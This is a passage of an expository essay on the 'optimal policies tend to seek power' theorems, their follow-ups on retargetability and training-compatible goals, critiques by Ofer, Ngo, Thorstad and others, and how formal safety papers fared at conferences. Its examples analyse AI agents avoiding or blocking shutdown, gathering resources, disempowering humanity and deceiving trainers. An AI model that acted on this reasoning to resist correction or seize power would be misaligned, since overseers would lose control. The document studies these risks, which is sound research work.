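The first result holds at every discount rate. If the options from one state contain a copy of the options from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions. Similarly, if one action leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of what another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either part any other way, the first action tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal.

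Turner gave an everyday example in a 2021 interview on AXRP. Before going shopping, you can ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of your life. After the insult, you can do everything you could have done after asking, except get a lift. The options after the insult are a copy of some of the options after the request, so asking is better for most shopping lists.

The match has to be exact, which Turner called "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". The robot in the lobby doesn't meet it, because in the table above, shutting down gives visits of 1 and 9, while going to the kitchen gives 1, 0.9 and 8.1, and no swap of states turns the first list into the second. If the robot had to pass through a cupboard on its way to shutdown, both lists would be 1, 0.9 and 8.1, and the result would apply. This symmetry guarantees the tendency but isn't necessary for it. Even without the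 cupboard, staying on is optimal with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$ under the random rewards from before, or 72.5% when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

The second result is easier to apply because it covers only agents that maximize average reward, the limiting case where $\gamma$ is 1. Delays and detours no longer matter, so we can compare only where the agent ends up. This can be a single state or a cycle, such as a robot patrolling two rooms forever and spending half its time in each. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the agent's other potentially optimal outcomes. Then for most reward functions, the agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger set.

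It follows that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever, as long as they have at least one alternative. This applies to the kitchen as much as to *off*, since 18 of the 24 assignments also put the best outcome outside the kitchen. Turner and colleagues note that tending not to end up in a state doesn't mean avoiding it, because a robot may pass through an ordinary resting place on its way somewhere else. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter one. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and the paper concludes that in many such cases average-optimal policies tend to avoid it.

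The paper's larger example is Pac-Man, with a ghost just to the player's left. Going left leads to a game-over state, while going right keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, even though few of those functions resemble the game's own score.

The result depends heavily on how the modeller describes the outcomes. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked what would happen if Pac-Man had the same game-over screen however the game ended. Turner replied that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. He also accepted that such far-sighted agents would be a poor model of a smart player in that case, and suggested looking instead at agents that discount the future slightly. Similarly, if the robot's designer treats the three rooms as a single state called *on*, the vote is tied.

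Thorstad reverses the count by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the robot could choose between its three rooms and nine dream states, the best of the twelve outcomes would be in Dreamland for three quarters of the assignments, so by the same theorem, going there would be optimal for most of them.

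### Why swapping rewards proves it

The proof pairs each reward assignment that favours shutting down with one that favours staying on. Suppose *off* has a reward of 4 and the kitchen has 3, so the robot should shut down. If we swap the two rewards, it should go to the kitchen. No two assignments share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original assignment. Therefore, at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutting down.

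The same argument works for larger sets. Let $L$ be the smaller set of outcomes, $B$ the larger one, and $C$ the copy of $L$ inside $B$. Write $\text{best}(L;R)$ for the highest average reward in $L$ under reward function $R$, and $R'$ for the reward function after the swap. If $L$ beats $B$ under $R$, then

$$\text{best}(L;R') = \text{best}(C;R) \le \text{best}(B;R) < \text{best}(L;R) = \text{best}(C;R') \le \text{best}(B;R').$$

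The two equalities hold because the swap exchanges the rewards of $L$ and $C$. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that $L$ won. The other two steps hold because $C$ is part of $B$. Together, these steps show that $B$ beats $L$ after the swap. The requirement about shared states prevents the swap from improving a third option enough to beat them both.

This proof uses one swap, so it guarantees only that at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown. The robot has three swaps, one for each room, and together they turn the six assignments that favour shutdown into 18 different ones that don't. The 2021 paper leaves open whether extra swaps guarantee a larger majority in general. Turner and Tadepalli proved a year later that they do.

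Optimal actions do not always seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal value, so the theorems are not true by definition. Turner's example on AXRP is someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one, and could add the last place by spending a step on an upgrade. The upgrade increases power slightly, but for most destinations it is a waste of time. In a numerical example from an appendix to the paper, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Seeking POWER does tend to be optimal when the choice is between two separate sets of long-run outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

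### The conditions, and a ghost that moves at random

The theorems cover only MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent sees the whole state, so they don't apply to the coffee robot that couldn't see into the corridor.

The theorems also assume that the agent's policy is optimal, which can make POWER misleading for real agents. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They also compare two states. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to find, while the second leads to one easy outcome and two more that each require a single correct action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. POWER is usually higher in the second state, although any agent that has to learn by trial would in practice have more control from the first. Turner and colleagues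 define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows, but their theorems are about the original.

Exact symmetry is the condition that fails most easily. Turner and colleagues mention that "irregular stochasticity", or uneven randomness, can make it hard to satisfy. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random. Walking into a nearby ghost still leads to one particular game-over state for certain. If Pac-Man survives, however, every policy spreads its probability over many later game-over states, because the final screen includes the wandering ghost's position. Swapping labels can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the larger set no longer contains a copy of the smaller one, and the theorem doesn't apply.

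This might look like a technicality, since Pac-Man still has far more to do alive than dead. But for the robot, randomness can make the conclusion false as well as unproved. Suppose the hallway doors are unreliable. The robot gets into the room it chose with probability 0.8, and into each of the other two with probability 0.1. Shutdown still works every time. The number of assignments that favour staying on now depends on the rewards:

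| Four rewards to assign | Favour staying on, reliable doors | Favour staying on, unreliable doors |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 18 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| 100, 98, 96, 0 | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

In the last row, three outcomes are good and one is terrible. If *off* is one of the good ones, the robot should choose it, because its outcome is certain and the hallway carries a 10% risk of the terrible room. Most permutations therefore favour shutdown, which disproves the claim that in every orbit at least as many permutations favour staying on as favour shutdown.

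If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, staying on is still optimal 67.5% of the time, down from 75% with reliable doors. This fits Turner's comments on AXRP that changing one probability by 0.0001 shouldn't make the theorems go "out the window" and that some slightly weaker version probably holds. The 2021 paper doesn't prove such a version, which would have to give up either the claim about every orbit or the full generality of the rewards.

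How much this matters depends on what the theorems are for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a later formalization with a similar definition of power, argues that results that need substantial assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. It suggests that such results are more likely to predict what agents do where absolute or nearly absolute power is within their reach.

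### Retargetability

The swapping proof uses optimality only to show that exchanging the rewards also exchanges the robot's choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), also published at NeurIPS, turns this observation into a more general theorem.

They consider any procedure that takes a setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and chooses among outcomes. Let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that it chooses an outcome in set $A$. The procedure is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there are $n$ permutations that do the following to every setting under which $A$ is more likely than $B$:

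1. Each permutation produces a setting under which $B$ is more likely than $A$.
2. Each new setting is one that the procedure accepts.
3. No two permutations produce the same new setting, even if they start from different ones.

The theorem is that when these requirements hold, every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as settings that favour $A$. The third requirement prevents double counting. For the robot with reliable doors, $n$ is 3, which is exactly the ratio in the original count of 18 to 6.

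The theorem also applies to some decision-makers that don't try to choose the best outcome. A robot that always chooses the *worst* available outcome stays on in 18 of 24 cases, because *off* is the worst outcome in only six. A robot that picks among the four outcomes at random chooses a room three times out of four, whatever the rewards are. Picking outcomes at random is different from pressing buttons at random, just as, in Turner and Tadepalli's comparison, driving to a random destination is different from randomly turning the steering wheel. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes meets the theorem's condition when one set of outcomes contains enough copies of the other, but a robot that always shuts down, whatever its setting, does not.

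Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. Its rare rewards make it notoriously hard for reinforcement learning. They first analyze the opening move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. They prove that a simple learner, which tries moves, estimates their rewards and then repeats the best one, is 4-retargetable from "down" to the other four. The theorem applies to a learned policy, although a very small one.

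They then ask whether training would produce an agent that leaves the first room if its reward depends on which items it holds at the end. DQN, a well-known method from 2015, never learns to leave the room, whatever the items are worth, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that it would stay in the first room only if the key there was worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values would then make it leave to get the sword. By their own description, though, an agent that leaves can finish with both items, which are worth more than the key alone whenever both have positive value. An agent that maximized this reward would therefore always leave, even without the swap.

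They speculate from this that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. People value a training method because it can produce agents for many tasks. Go-Explore, which solved the game, can reach far more of the temple than DQN. They infer that, for most reward functions, sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would train agents that seek power in the real world.

The theorem drops the assumption of optimality and doesn't require a finite environment, though Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states. But applying it requires showing that a given training process is retargetable. For large neural networks, they give only an informal argument, which they label speculation, that different reward functions would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They also cite Turner's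 view that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues that reward. Even for Montezuma's Revenge, some of the analysis is only semi-formal, and the proofs in the appendix take several pages.

### Goals that fit the training

All these counts include every permutation of a reward function, but training rules out most of those permutations. For example, a robot that has learned to make coffee evidently doesn't have a goal under which coffee is worthless. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals that training doesn't rule out.

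They call these the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit that experience perfectly. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

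Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. The agent never visited this state in training and can't get from it to any state it did visit. The rewards that its learned goal assigns to the new states had no effect on its training rewards. Krakovna and Kramar therefore argue that permuting the new states' rewards gives a goal that still fits the training.

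The swap exchanges the reward for shutdown with the reward for a *recurrent* state, one the agent can keep returning to. In this version the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, not forever as in the 2021 model. Let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1. If $V$ is greater than 1 and rewards are never negative, shutdown can be optimal only when its reward is the larger of the two. After the swap, the agent can stay on and expect a discounted return of at least $V$ times that larger reward, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

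Ignoring ties, an agent with $n$ suitable recurrent states avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals. With ten such states, this lower bound is about 91%. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state is suitable if the agent can reach it within 22 steps and then stay there. As the discount factor approaches 1, every reachable recurrent state becomes suitable.

Krakovna and Kramar relax the assumption that the agent's goal could be any permutation. They assume instead that training gives the agent a goal, that this goal amounts to a reward function, and that it is drawn at random from the compatible set. They still assume that the agent acts optimally for its goal, that the environment is finite, and that the discount factor is high enough. They list most of these assumptions as simplifications for later work to relax.

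The proof also seems to need an unlisted assumption that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. Suppose the coffee robot could have left the training kitchen and entered an unfamiliar building. A goal that placed an enormous reward in that building would have made leaving optimal, so a robot that stayed and made coffee can't have had that goal. Permuting the rewards of the new states could then turn a compatible goal into an incompatible one.

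The assumption of a random draw is harder to defend. It makes the rewards in new states unrelated to anything the agent learned, but trained systems usually carry over some of what they learned. Even the agent that ignored the moved coin ran to the end of the level, as it had throughout training. A goal drawn at random from all those compatible with its training would be much less likely to send it there.

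## What the power-seeking theorems were taken to prove

The theorems that NeurIPS published in 2021 are about optimal policies in finite environments with particular symmetries, and their models contain nothing called a resource. Turner and colleagues at first claimed much more, but they scaled back their claims as they made the mathematics more general in repeated revisions between December 2019 and January 2023.

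### From "yes" to a conjecture

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues wanted to settle the dispute over whether machines would seek power without being programmed to. An early version of the paper included a theorem headed "Power is roughly instrumentally convergent". They wrote that it "answers yes, optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources", and that it also answers yes to whether such agents will avoid deactivation. They took the theorem to imply that most real-world reinforcement learning agents would be "malign" if they planned far ahead and acted optimally.

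Applying this theorem to resources requires a further claim, that holding resources in the real world is like having many reachable states in an MDP. Just before that conclusion, Turner and colleagues admitted that nobody could calculate POWER for a realistic environment, and that predictions would have to draw on intuition and toy examples as well as the theorem.

The theorem was also easy to misread. In the paper's illustration, one next state contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, so an agent with a random goal is at least 50 times as likely to have an optimal policy that goes to the first state as one that goes to the second. A reader could easily think the first state has 100 times the POWER of the second, which is impossible because every state's POWER is between 0.5 and 1 when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1.

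The theorem is about a state's *contribution*, which counts the value of the best plan only when that plan goes through the state. For the robot in the lobby, the best of four random rewards averages 0.8. If the robot is very patient, its best plan goes through the hallway three quarters of the time, so the hallway contributes 0.6 and *off* contributes 0.2. This three-to-one ratio equals the odds that the robot stays on. The theorem comes close to assuming what it proves, because a contribution already includes the probability that the state is on the best path. The theorem doesn't use the states' POWER, which is 0.75 for the hallway and 0.5 for *off*.

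Turner later rewrote the accompanying blog post for a review of 2019's posts on the forum LessWrong and corrected a misreading of one of the results.

A later version of the paper, still under the 2019 title, replaced the theorem with a cleaner one based on counting. If an agent is patient enough and can stop for good in any of several states, each of those states is equally likely to be the best one to end in. In a grid with eleven such squares, the agent avoids any particular square for 10/11 of reward functions. If that square represents shutdown and the agent will end up there by default, then acting to prevent shutdown is optimal for the same 10/11, "no matter how complex the preventative action".

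This result assumed a deterministic world in which every state's reward came from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues explained that without a shared distribution they "could not prove much of interest", because a tailored distribution could favour any part of the environment. The published paper removes both restrictions by counting permutations, but its symmetry conditions still exclude many stochastic environments.

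The title changed to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and in the published version, which Thorstad quotes, the researchers only "conjecture" that very patient optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They cautioned that agents often can't observe everything relevant, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They still wrote that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

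NeurIPS selected the paper for a spotlight, which most accepted papers don't receive. The conference's decision can't explain why the paper weakened its claim about resources to a conjecture, because the conjecture was already in the June 2021 version, months before NeurIPS announced its accepted papers. The last version, from January 2023, warns that learned policies can differ from optimal ones.

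### Nineteen definitions

Some of the closest public scrutiny came from the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. A reader named Ofer, who had spent more than 40 hours on successive drafts, counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in the June 2021 version. According to the abstract, optimal policies tend to seek power in certain environments, but Ofer could find no simple description of these environments or explanation of why results about them would be useful. Ofer also objected that the paper covered only one of Bostrom's five means, staying in existence. Ofer thought nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, even if a major conference accepted it.

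Turner rejected nearly all of this. He agreed that nobody should cite the paper that way, but thought that the current version was already more careful than most research and that the warning was a year out of date. When Ofer asked why this class of environments was interesting, Turner compared the theory to a hammer that he used regularly and that worked. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, gave Ofer the simple description he wanted, which was that in these environments one action leads to more long-run behaviours than another. Shimi granted that the paper contains no formal statement of this, and pointed out that its stated scope is a special case of Bostrom's thesis.

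Ofer's counterexample was more productive than the general argument. A car in a one-way street can stay where it is or drive on, but can't go back. Suppose there are five places to stop and the last represents shutdown. If the car is very patient and the five rewards are in random order, driving on is best this often:

| Car's position | Places it can still reach | Probability that driving on is best |
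|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4/5 |
| Second | 4 | 3/4 |
| Third | 3 | 2/3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1/2 |

In the first three positions, most reward functions favour driving on, although each move gives up an option and lowers the car's POWER. Turner replied that the car still tends not to end up in the last place, and it does so for only one reward ordering in five. Both were right, because the theorem about where an agent ends up applies to the street, but the claim that optimal actions seek POWER doesn't. That claim requires the two actions to lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and the car can still reach every place ahead of it if it waits. Turner acknowledged that the paper should have stated this principle. Turner and colleagues make a related point in an appendix, where they compare POWER to money, which people earn in order to spend.

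Ofer and Turner also disagreed about the paper's vase example. The paper suggested that optimal policies tend not to break a vase in the robot's path, because a robot can break an intact vase later but can't mend a broken one. Ofer swapped "broken" and "intact" in every reward function and found that as many goals favour a broken vase as an intact one. Turner explained that he had meant only that most agents would not break it *immediately*, which Ofer also doubted. The phrase "tends to avoid breaking the vase" covers both claims, and a reader who remembers only the phrase will probably remember the stronger claim.

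Most of Ofer's complaints were about presentation, since readers could get the conditions by combining two of the paper's results. The exception was Ofer's example of a randomly moving ghost in Pac-Man, which showed a real limit on what the theorems cover.

### Spherical cows

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to studying optimal policies at all. He said the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproductive success, and a person who had it would probably be born knowing enormous amounts of information. This doesn't help predict what real people do. Similarly, Ngo thought that a randomly initialized neural network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never acquire anything resembling a goal.

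Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. He argued that anyone who thinks a design is dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should be able to explain why. Ngo replied that almost none of these proofs hold for neural networks, and that people can understand imperfect agents without knowing the optimum. For example, he said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the video game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

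Turner then compared his model to the physicist's spherical cow, arguing that it is better to start with a sphere and then ask which differences from a real cow matter than to refuse to simplify. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite mass, so the model seemed to predict that it would roll downhill but really predicted that it would swallow the hill. Ngo thought an optimal policy was more like a cheat sheet than a very high level of skill, and that the two look alike only in very simple problems.

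Turner's best argument did not require the agent to be optimal. He could predict that Garry Kasparov would not let him win a chess game in two moves, even though he couldn't predict Kasparov's opening. If even people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a capable machine should see it too. This is a good reply to the complaint about infinite mass, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable decision-makers later gave it some formal support.

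However, it assumes that the machine has a goal of the relevant kind. Ngo's last objection was that the goals a system learns may be very different from the reward functions people train it on. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing ones that plan towards outcomes. In that case, counting reward functions would reveal little about the agents.

Turner eventually added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been very right and that ignoring him was a serious error that made the work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan, but not about optimal policies for a reward function. In 2023 his verdict was "practically irrelevant to alignment".

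The proofs work unchanged if $R$ is read as the agent's own goal instead of its training reward. But to apply the result, someone would then have to know which goals training might produce and count over those, and the 2021 paper has no model of training.

### What the case for catastrophe needs

Philosophers have asked how much the theorems would add to the wider argument that AI could end in catastrophe. Thorstad uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Instrumental convergence is meant to support the third and fourth premises.

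| Premise | How the theorems bear on it |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | Not at all |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Not at all |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | Indirectly, if most goals favour power |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | Directly, if POWER is the right kind of power |
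| This scales to the disempowerment of all humanity | The shutdown result weakens one objection |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | Not at all |

Thorstad argues that the fourth premise leads to the fifth only if many kinds of agent are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Agents can find power useful and sometimes pursue it without going that far, just as most people sometimes pursue power but almost nobody tries to rule the world.

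Thorstad's first objection is that the shutdown result concerns the wrong premise. The result suggests that a machine already trying to take over would resist being switched off, which matters for the fifth premise, but it doesn't show that the machine would try to take over. One reply is that the paper grew out of a debate with sceptics like LeCun, and the shutdown result was meant to answer them. They thought that machines, not having evolved, would have no survival instinct, and the theorems do show that optimal agents can resist shutdown without one. So the objection doesn't refute the theorems, but it does count against citing them for the fourth premise.

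The fourth premise needs something like the conjecture about resources, and Thorstad considers two ways to argue for it. The first is that preserving options requires taking resources, both to use the options and to stop people from interfering. Thorstad responds by citing J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which also finds that rational agents tend to keep options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving the machine with fewer agents to interact with. Tending to preserve options also doesn't mean tending to make them as secure as possible. For example, leaving a door unlocked preserves the option of using it, even without a guard to keep it unlocked.

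The best reply to Gallow is that an off switch threatens all the machine's options at once. The coffee robot blocked its switch whenever the chance of shutdown, $p$, exceeded $1-\gamma$, so a patient enough robot would guard against even a tiny risk. Patience also answers part of Thorstad's point that someone can want money and still not rob a bank. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless run will accept any temporary loss to reach a slightly better permanent outcome. But if the agent's goal gives substantial weight to people's freedom, disempowering humanity lowers its reward at every later step. The reply therefore works only for agents that care little about people, and the argument was supposed to show that such agents are likely.

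The second way relies on the word "power". In the theorems, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad observes that an agent might seek this kind of power in order to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Defenders can reply, as Omohundro and Bostrom do, that different agents need the same limited matter and energy, so even a harmless goal can lead to conflict. That may well be true, but the theorems don't show it, because Turner and colleagues left settings with more than one agent to future work, and power over humans is undefined in a model without humans.

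### Dreamland again

Adding Thorstad's Dreamland, the large region where an agent counts sheep forever, reversed the count, so that most goals favoured leaving the real world. Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma for defenders of the counting argument. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy solution, which is to tell their machines about it. If they reply that a clever agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, they have abandoned the argument, because the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do.

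The second option is better for defenders. In the earlier example, with three rooms and nine dream states, Dreamland was best for three quarters of the reward assignments. If the robot's goal treats all nine dream states alike, only four outcomes remain, and Dreamland is best for a quarter of the assignments. The theorem is correct in both cases. The result changes because the second count reflects which differences the robot cares about.

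Defenders can also argue that treating shutdown as a single outcome isn't arbitrary. The world can go on in many ways after a robot switches off, but the robot no longer chooses among them. In Dreamland it still chooses, though only among things that don't matter for most goals. This distinguishes shutdown from Dreamland, but it depends on an assumption about what most goals are like.

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a later formalization. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but it may not help much with prediction, because it isn't always possible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. He finds results of this kind more predictive when near-absolute power is within reach. Defenders can reply that this is exactly the case that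 worries them, since taking control of everything would give an agent more power on almost any definition. Whether real systems will have such an opportunity is an empirical question that can't be settled by theorems about MDPs.

### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's last objection is to the permutations themselves. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most permutations of its values would have kept it running. The number of such permutations matters only if the agent could easily have had one of those other sets of values.

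To show how misleading this can be, Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Helping her is worth 1 to Thorstad, robbing her −100, blackmailing her −150 and murdering her −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice. This is the same count as for the robot in the lobby, but it doesn't mean Thorstad was lucky not to become a criminal. Upbringing and moral learning made those 18 assignments very unlikely, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make a preference for crime more likely.

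This seems right as a point about the theorems. They count each permutation equally, and nothing in the proof connects that equal weight to the probability that training produces the corresponding goal. Krakovna and Kramar try to connect them by counting only goals that fit the training, but they still have to assume that training selects one of these at random.

In early versions of the paper, Turner and colleagues replied that designers need a specific reason to believe their intended reward function will not end in catastrophe. They weren't worried that people would build powerful agents with randomly selected goals. On this reading, the count puts the burden of proof on the designer and doesn't predict what any machine will do. If most possible goals are dangerous, something in the training has to exclude them.

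Thorstad offers such a reason, which is that language models learn a great deal about human morality from their training data. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer quickly, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent with a task to finish. Thorstad notes elsewhere in the paper that a system planning to disempower people would have no reason to admit it. The analogy with the old lady has a similar weakness. Thorstad can be confident of having ordinary human values because so many other people developed in roughly the same way and ended up with them, but the question in dispute is whether training does the same for machines.

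### Title, summary and citation

None of these critics found a false theorem in the published paper. The theorems' faults are in their scope, since they require exact symmetries, cover only a single agent, and don't account for training. The published version discloses some of these limits, including its reliance on optimal policies.

The title, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", is harder to defend. "Tend" refers to a count of permutations, but most readers will read it as a claim about probability. "Seek" means only that an action leads to states with more POWER, and the definition doesn't require the agent to want power or even to represent it. Readers can also confuse the technical meaning of "power" with the ordinary one, a problem Lipton and Steinhardt warned about in their criticism of suggestive definitions. A title such as "In environments with certain symmetries, more reward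 functions favour the larger set of outcomes" would have attracted less attention, but would also have been harder to cite as proof that AI is dangerous.

Some readers also misread the paper. In the forum dispute, Ofer mentioned that an influential critic of AI safety arguments seemed to have mistaken an earlier version for a formalization of the whole instrumental convergence thesis. Turner answered that the critic had read an older draft, and that the two had since discussed the new results. Thorstad, who read the published version closely, summarizes it as showing that agents tend to avoid states they can never leave. But the robot's four final outcomes are all states of that kind. It has to end up in one of them, and it tends to go where more of them are available.

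Thorstad's list of follow-up theorems also includes a 2020 work by "Turner and Schneider". According to the bibliography, this is "Could you merge with AI?", a handbook chapter on radical brain enhancement whose first author is Cody Turner, not Alexander Turner.

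## Formal papers that stayed out and informal papers that got in

CIRL, the off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems all appeared at major conferences with proofs, but this doesn't show that they were accepted because of their proofs. Other formal papers were rejected or appeared only at workshops, and at least one paper that argues for much the same conclusions was accepted at a leading conference without any theorems.

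### Formal work inside and outside the main conferences

Two of the earliest formalizations appeared at AAAI conference workshops, which are small meetings on a single topic, usually with lighter reviewing. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues gave an agent one utility function for ordinary operation and another for shutdown, with a button to switch between them. They showed that the agent has no reason to interfere with the button if it is compensated with extra utility for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down. Carey later tested this method. But the agent then has no reason to keep the button working either, and Soares and colleagues left that problem open.

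In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares divided a model universe into regions where an agent can spend and collect resources. They proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will still take that region's resources, because it can use them elsewhere. This theorem is closer to Omohundro's claim about resources than anything Turner and colleagues proved five years later. It appeared at a workshop, while NeurIPS published Turner and colleagues' paper, which proves theorems about keeping options open and offers only a conjecture about resources.

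So a theorem on the right subject was not enough to get a paper into a main conference. However, a workshop paper hasn't necessarily been rejected elsewhere, because researchers often take early work to workshops. For example, *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists a workshop poster by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell about the drawbacks of compliant robots in the off-switch game. Their full paper on obedience came out the following year.

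Formal work on shutdown did reach a main conference in 2016, when UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, accepted *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. Unlike the coffee robot's inequality, their result is about how agents learn. If people keep stopping a robot when it works outdoors, it may learn that working outdoors brings little reward, or that it should avoid people. Orseau and Armstrong defined what it means for interruptions not to distort learning in this way. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values each action as if the best actions will follow it, already meets the definition, and that a similar algorithm called Sarsa needs only a small change.

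ICLR rejected *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues submitted for its 2021 conference. The paper compares assistance games with the more common approach of learning a reward function first and then acting on it. It proves that the common approach is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance game, and uses small examples to show what an assistant gains by learning and acting at the same time.

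### A framework in search of a theorem

In 2017 Lawrence Chan, then an undergraduate, joined CHAI as an intern and worked with Hadfield-Menell on a version of CIRL in which people don't know their own reward function and have to learn it by trying things.

Chan wrote the first formal draft in less than a week, but solving the model was much harder. A CIRL robot needs a belief about $\theta$, while the robot in the new model needs a belief about the *person's* beliefs about $\theta$, which have many more dimensions. Chan therefore used PPO to train neural networks in simulation and ran an exact solver for hours to confirm that some of the results were optimal.

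ICML rejected the paper in April 2018. Chan recalls the reviews in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. The reviewers noted that the framework was general but most of the experiments covered one simple setting. They also asked what the takeaways were and whether any theorems supported them. Many thought PPO was solving for the human's behaviour, when it was training the robot.

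Chan then narrowed the project to that simple setting, the multi-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The smaller scope made results easier to prove. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the person and robot together learn which option is best, and proves a limit on the team's performance that depends on how much the person's choices reveal. HRI, a smaller conference on human–robot interaction, accepted the paper.

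Theory was only one of the changes between the rejected ICML version and the accepted paper, so the theorems may not explain the different outcome. Chan wrote much of the ICML version in the last two or three days, so the later paper was probably clearer as well as narrower. It also went to a different conference, which two of its authors particularly liked. Chan was also describing the reviews from memory, years later. Chan is now ambivalent about the revision because it removed most of what had made the original framework interesting. In a second post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan regrets that the published version never mentions CIRL and blames an overreaction to reviewers.

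Other framework papers overcame similar doubts without relying on new theorems. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (NeurIPS, 2020) presents a general framework for learning rewards from human behaviour. Some reviewers thought it might be closer to a literature review with a unifying theory attached, but after a discussion they agreed that it helped researchers compare existing algorithms and kinds of feedback. One reviewer recommended acceptance after seeing new experiments and analyses (NeurIPS, 2020). All the reviewers of *AvE* (NeurIPS, 2020) supported its method for assisting people without inferring their goals. The meta-reviewer praised its formulation and its results in a toy simulation and a user study, despite the simple test environments.

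### An informal paper at ICLR

Chan also co-authored the clearest example of an informal paper that got in, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024). It argues that advanced AI systems could learn to deceive the people training them, acquire goals nobody intended, and pursue those goals by gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are both on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. The lead author is the Richard Ngo who told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study.

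*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* began as a forum report of the same name, which translated earlier arguments about misalignment into the terms of deep learning. In the ICLR version, Ngo and colleagues call their work a position paper and say its main contribution is conceptual analysis of existing findings, not new theory or experiments. They consider it "crucial to engage in pre-formal analysis before severe risks materialize" because neural networks are too opaque for anyone to verify their reliability, new abilities can appear with little warning, and progress is fast.

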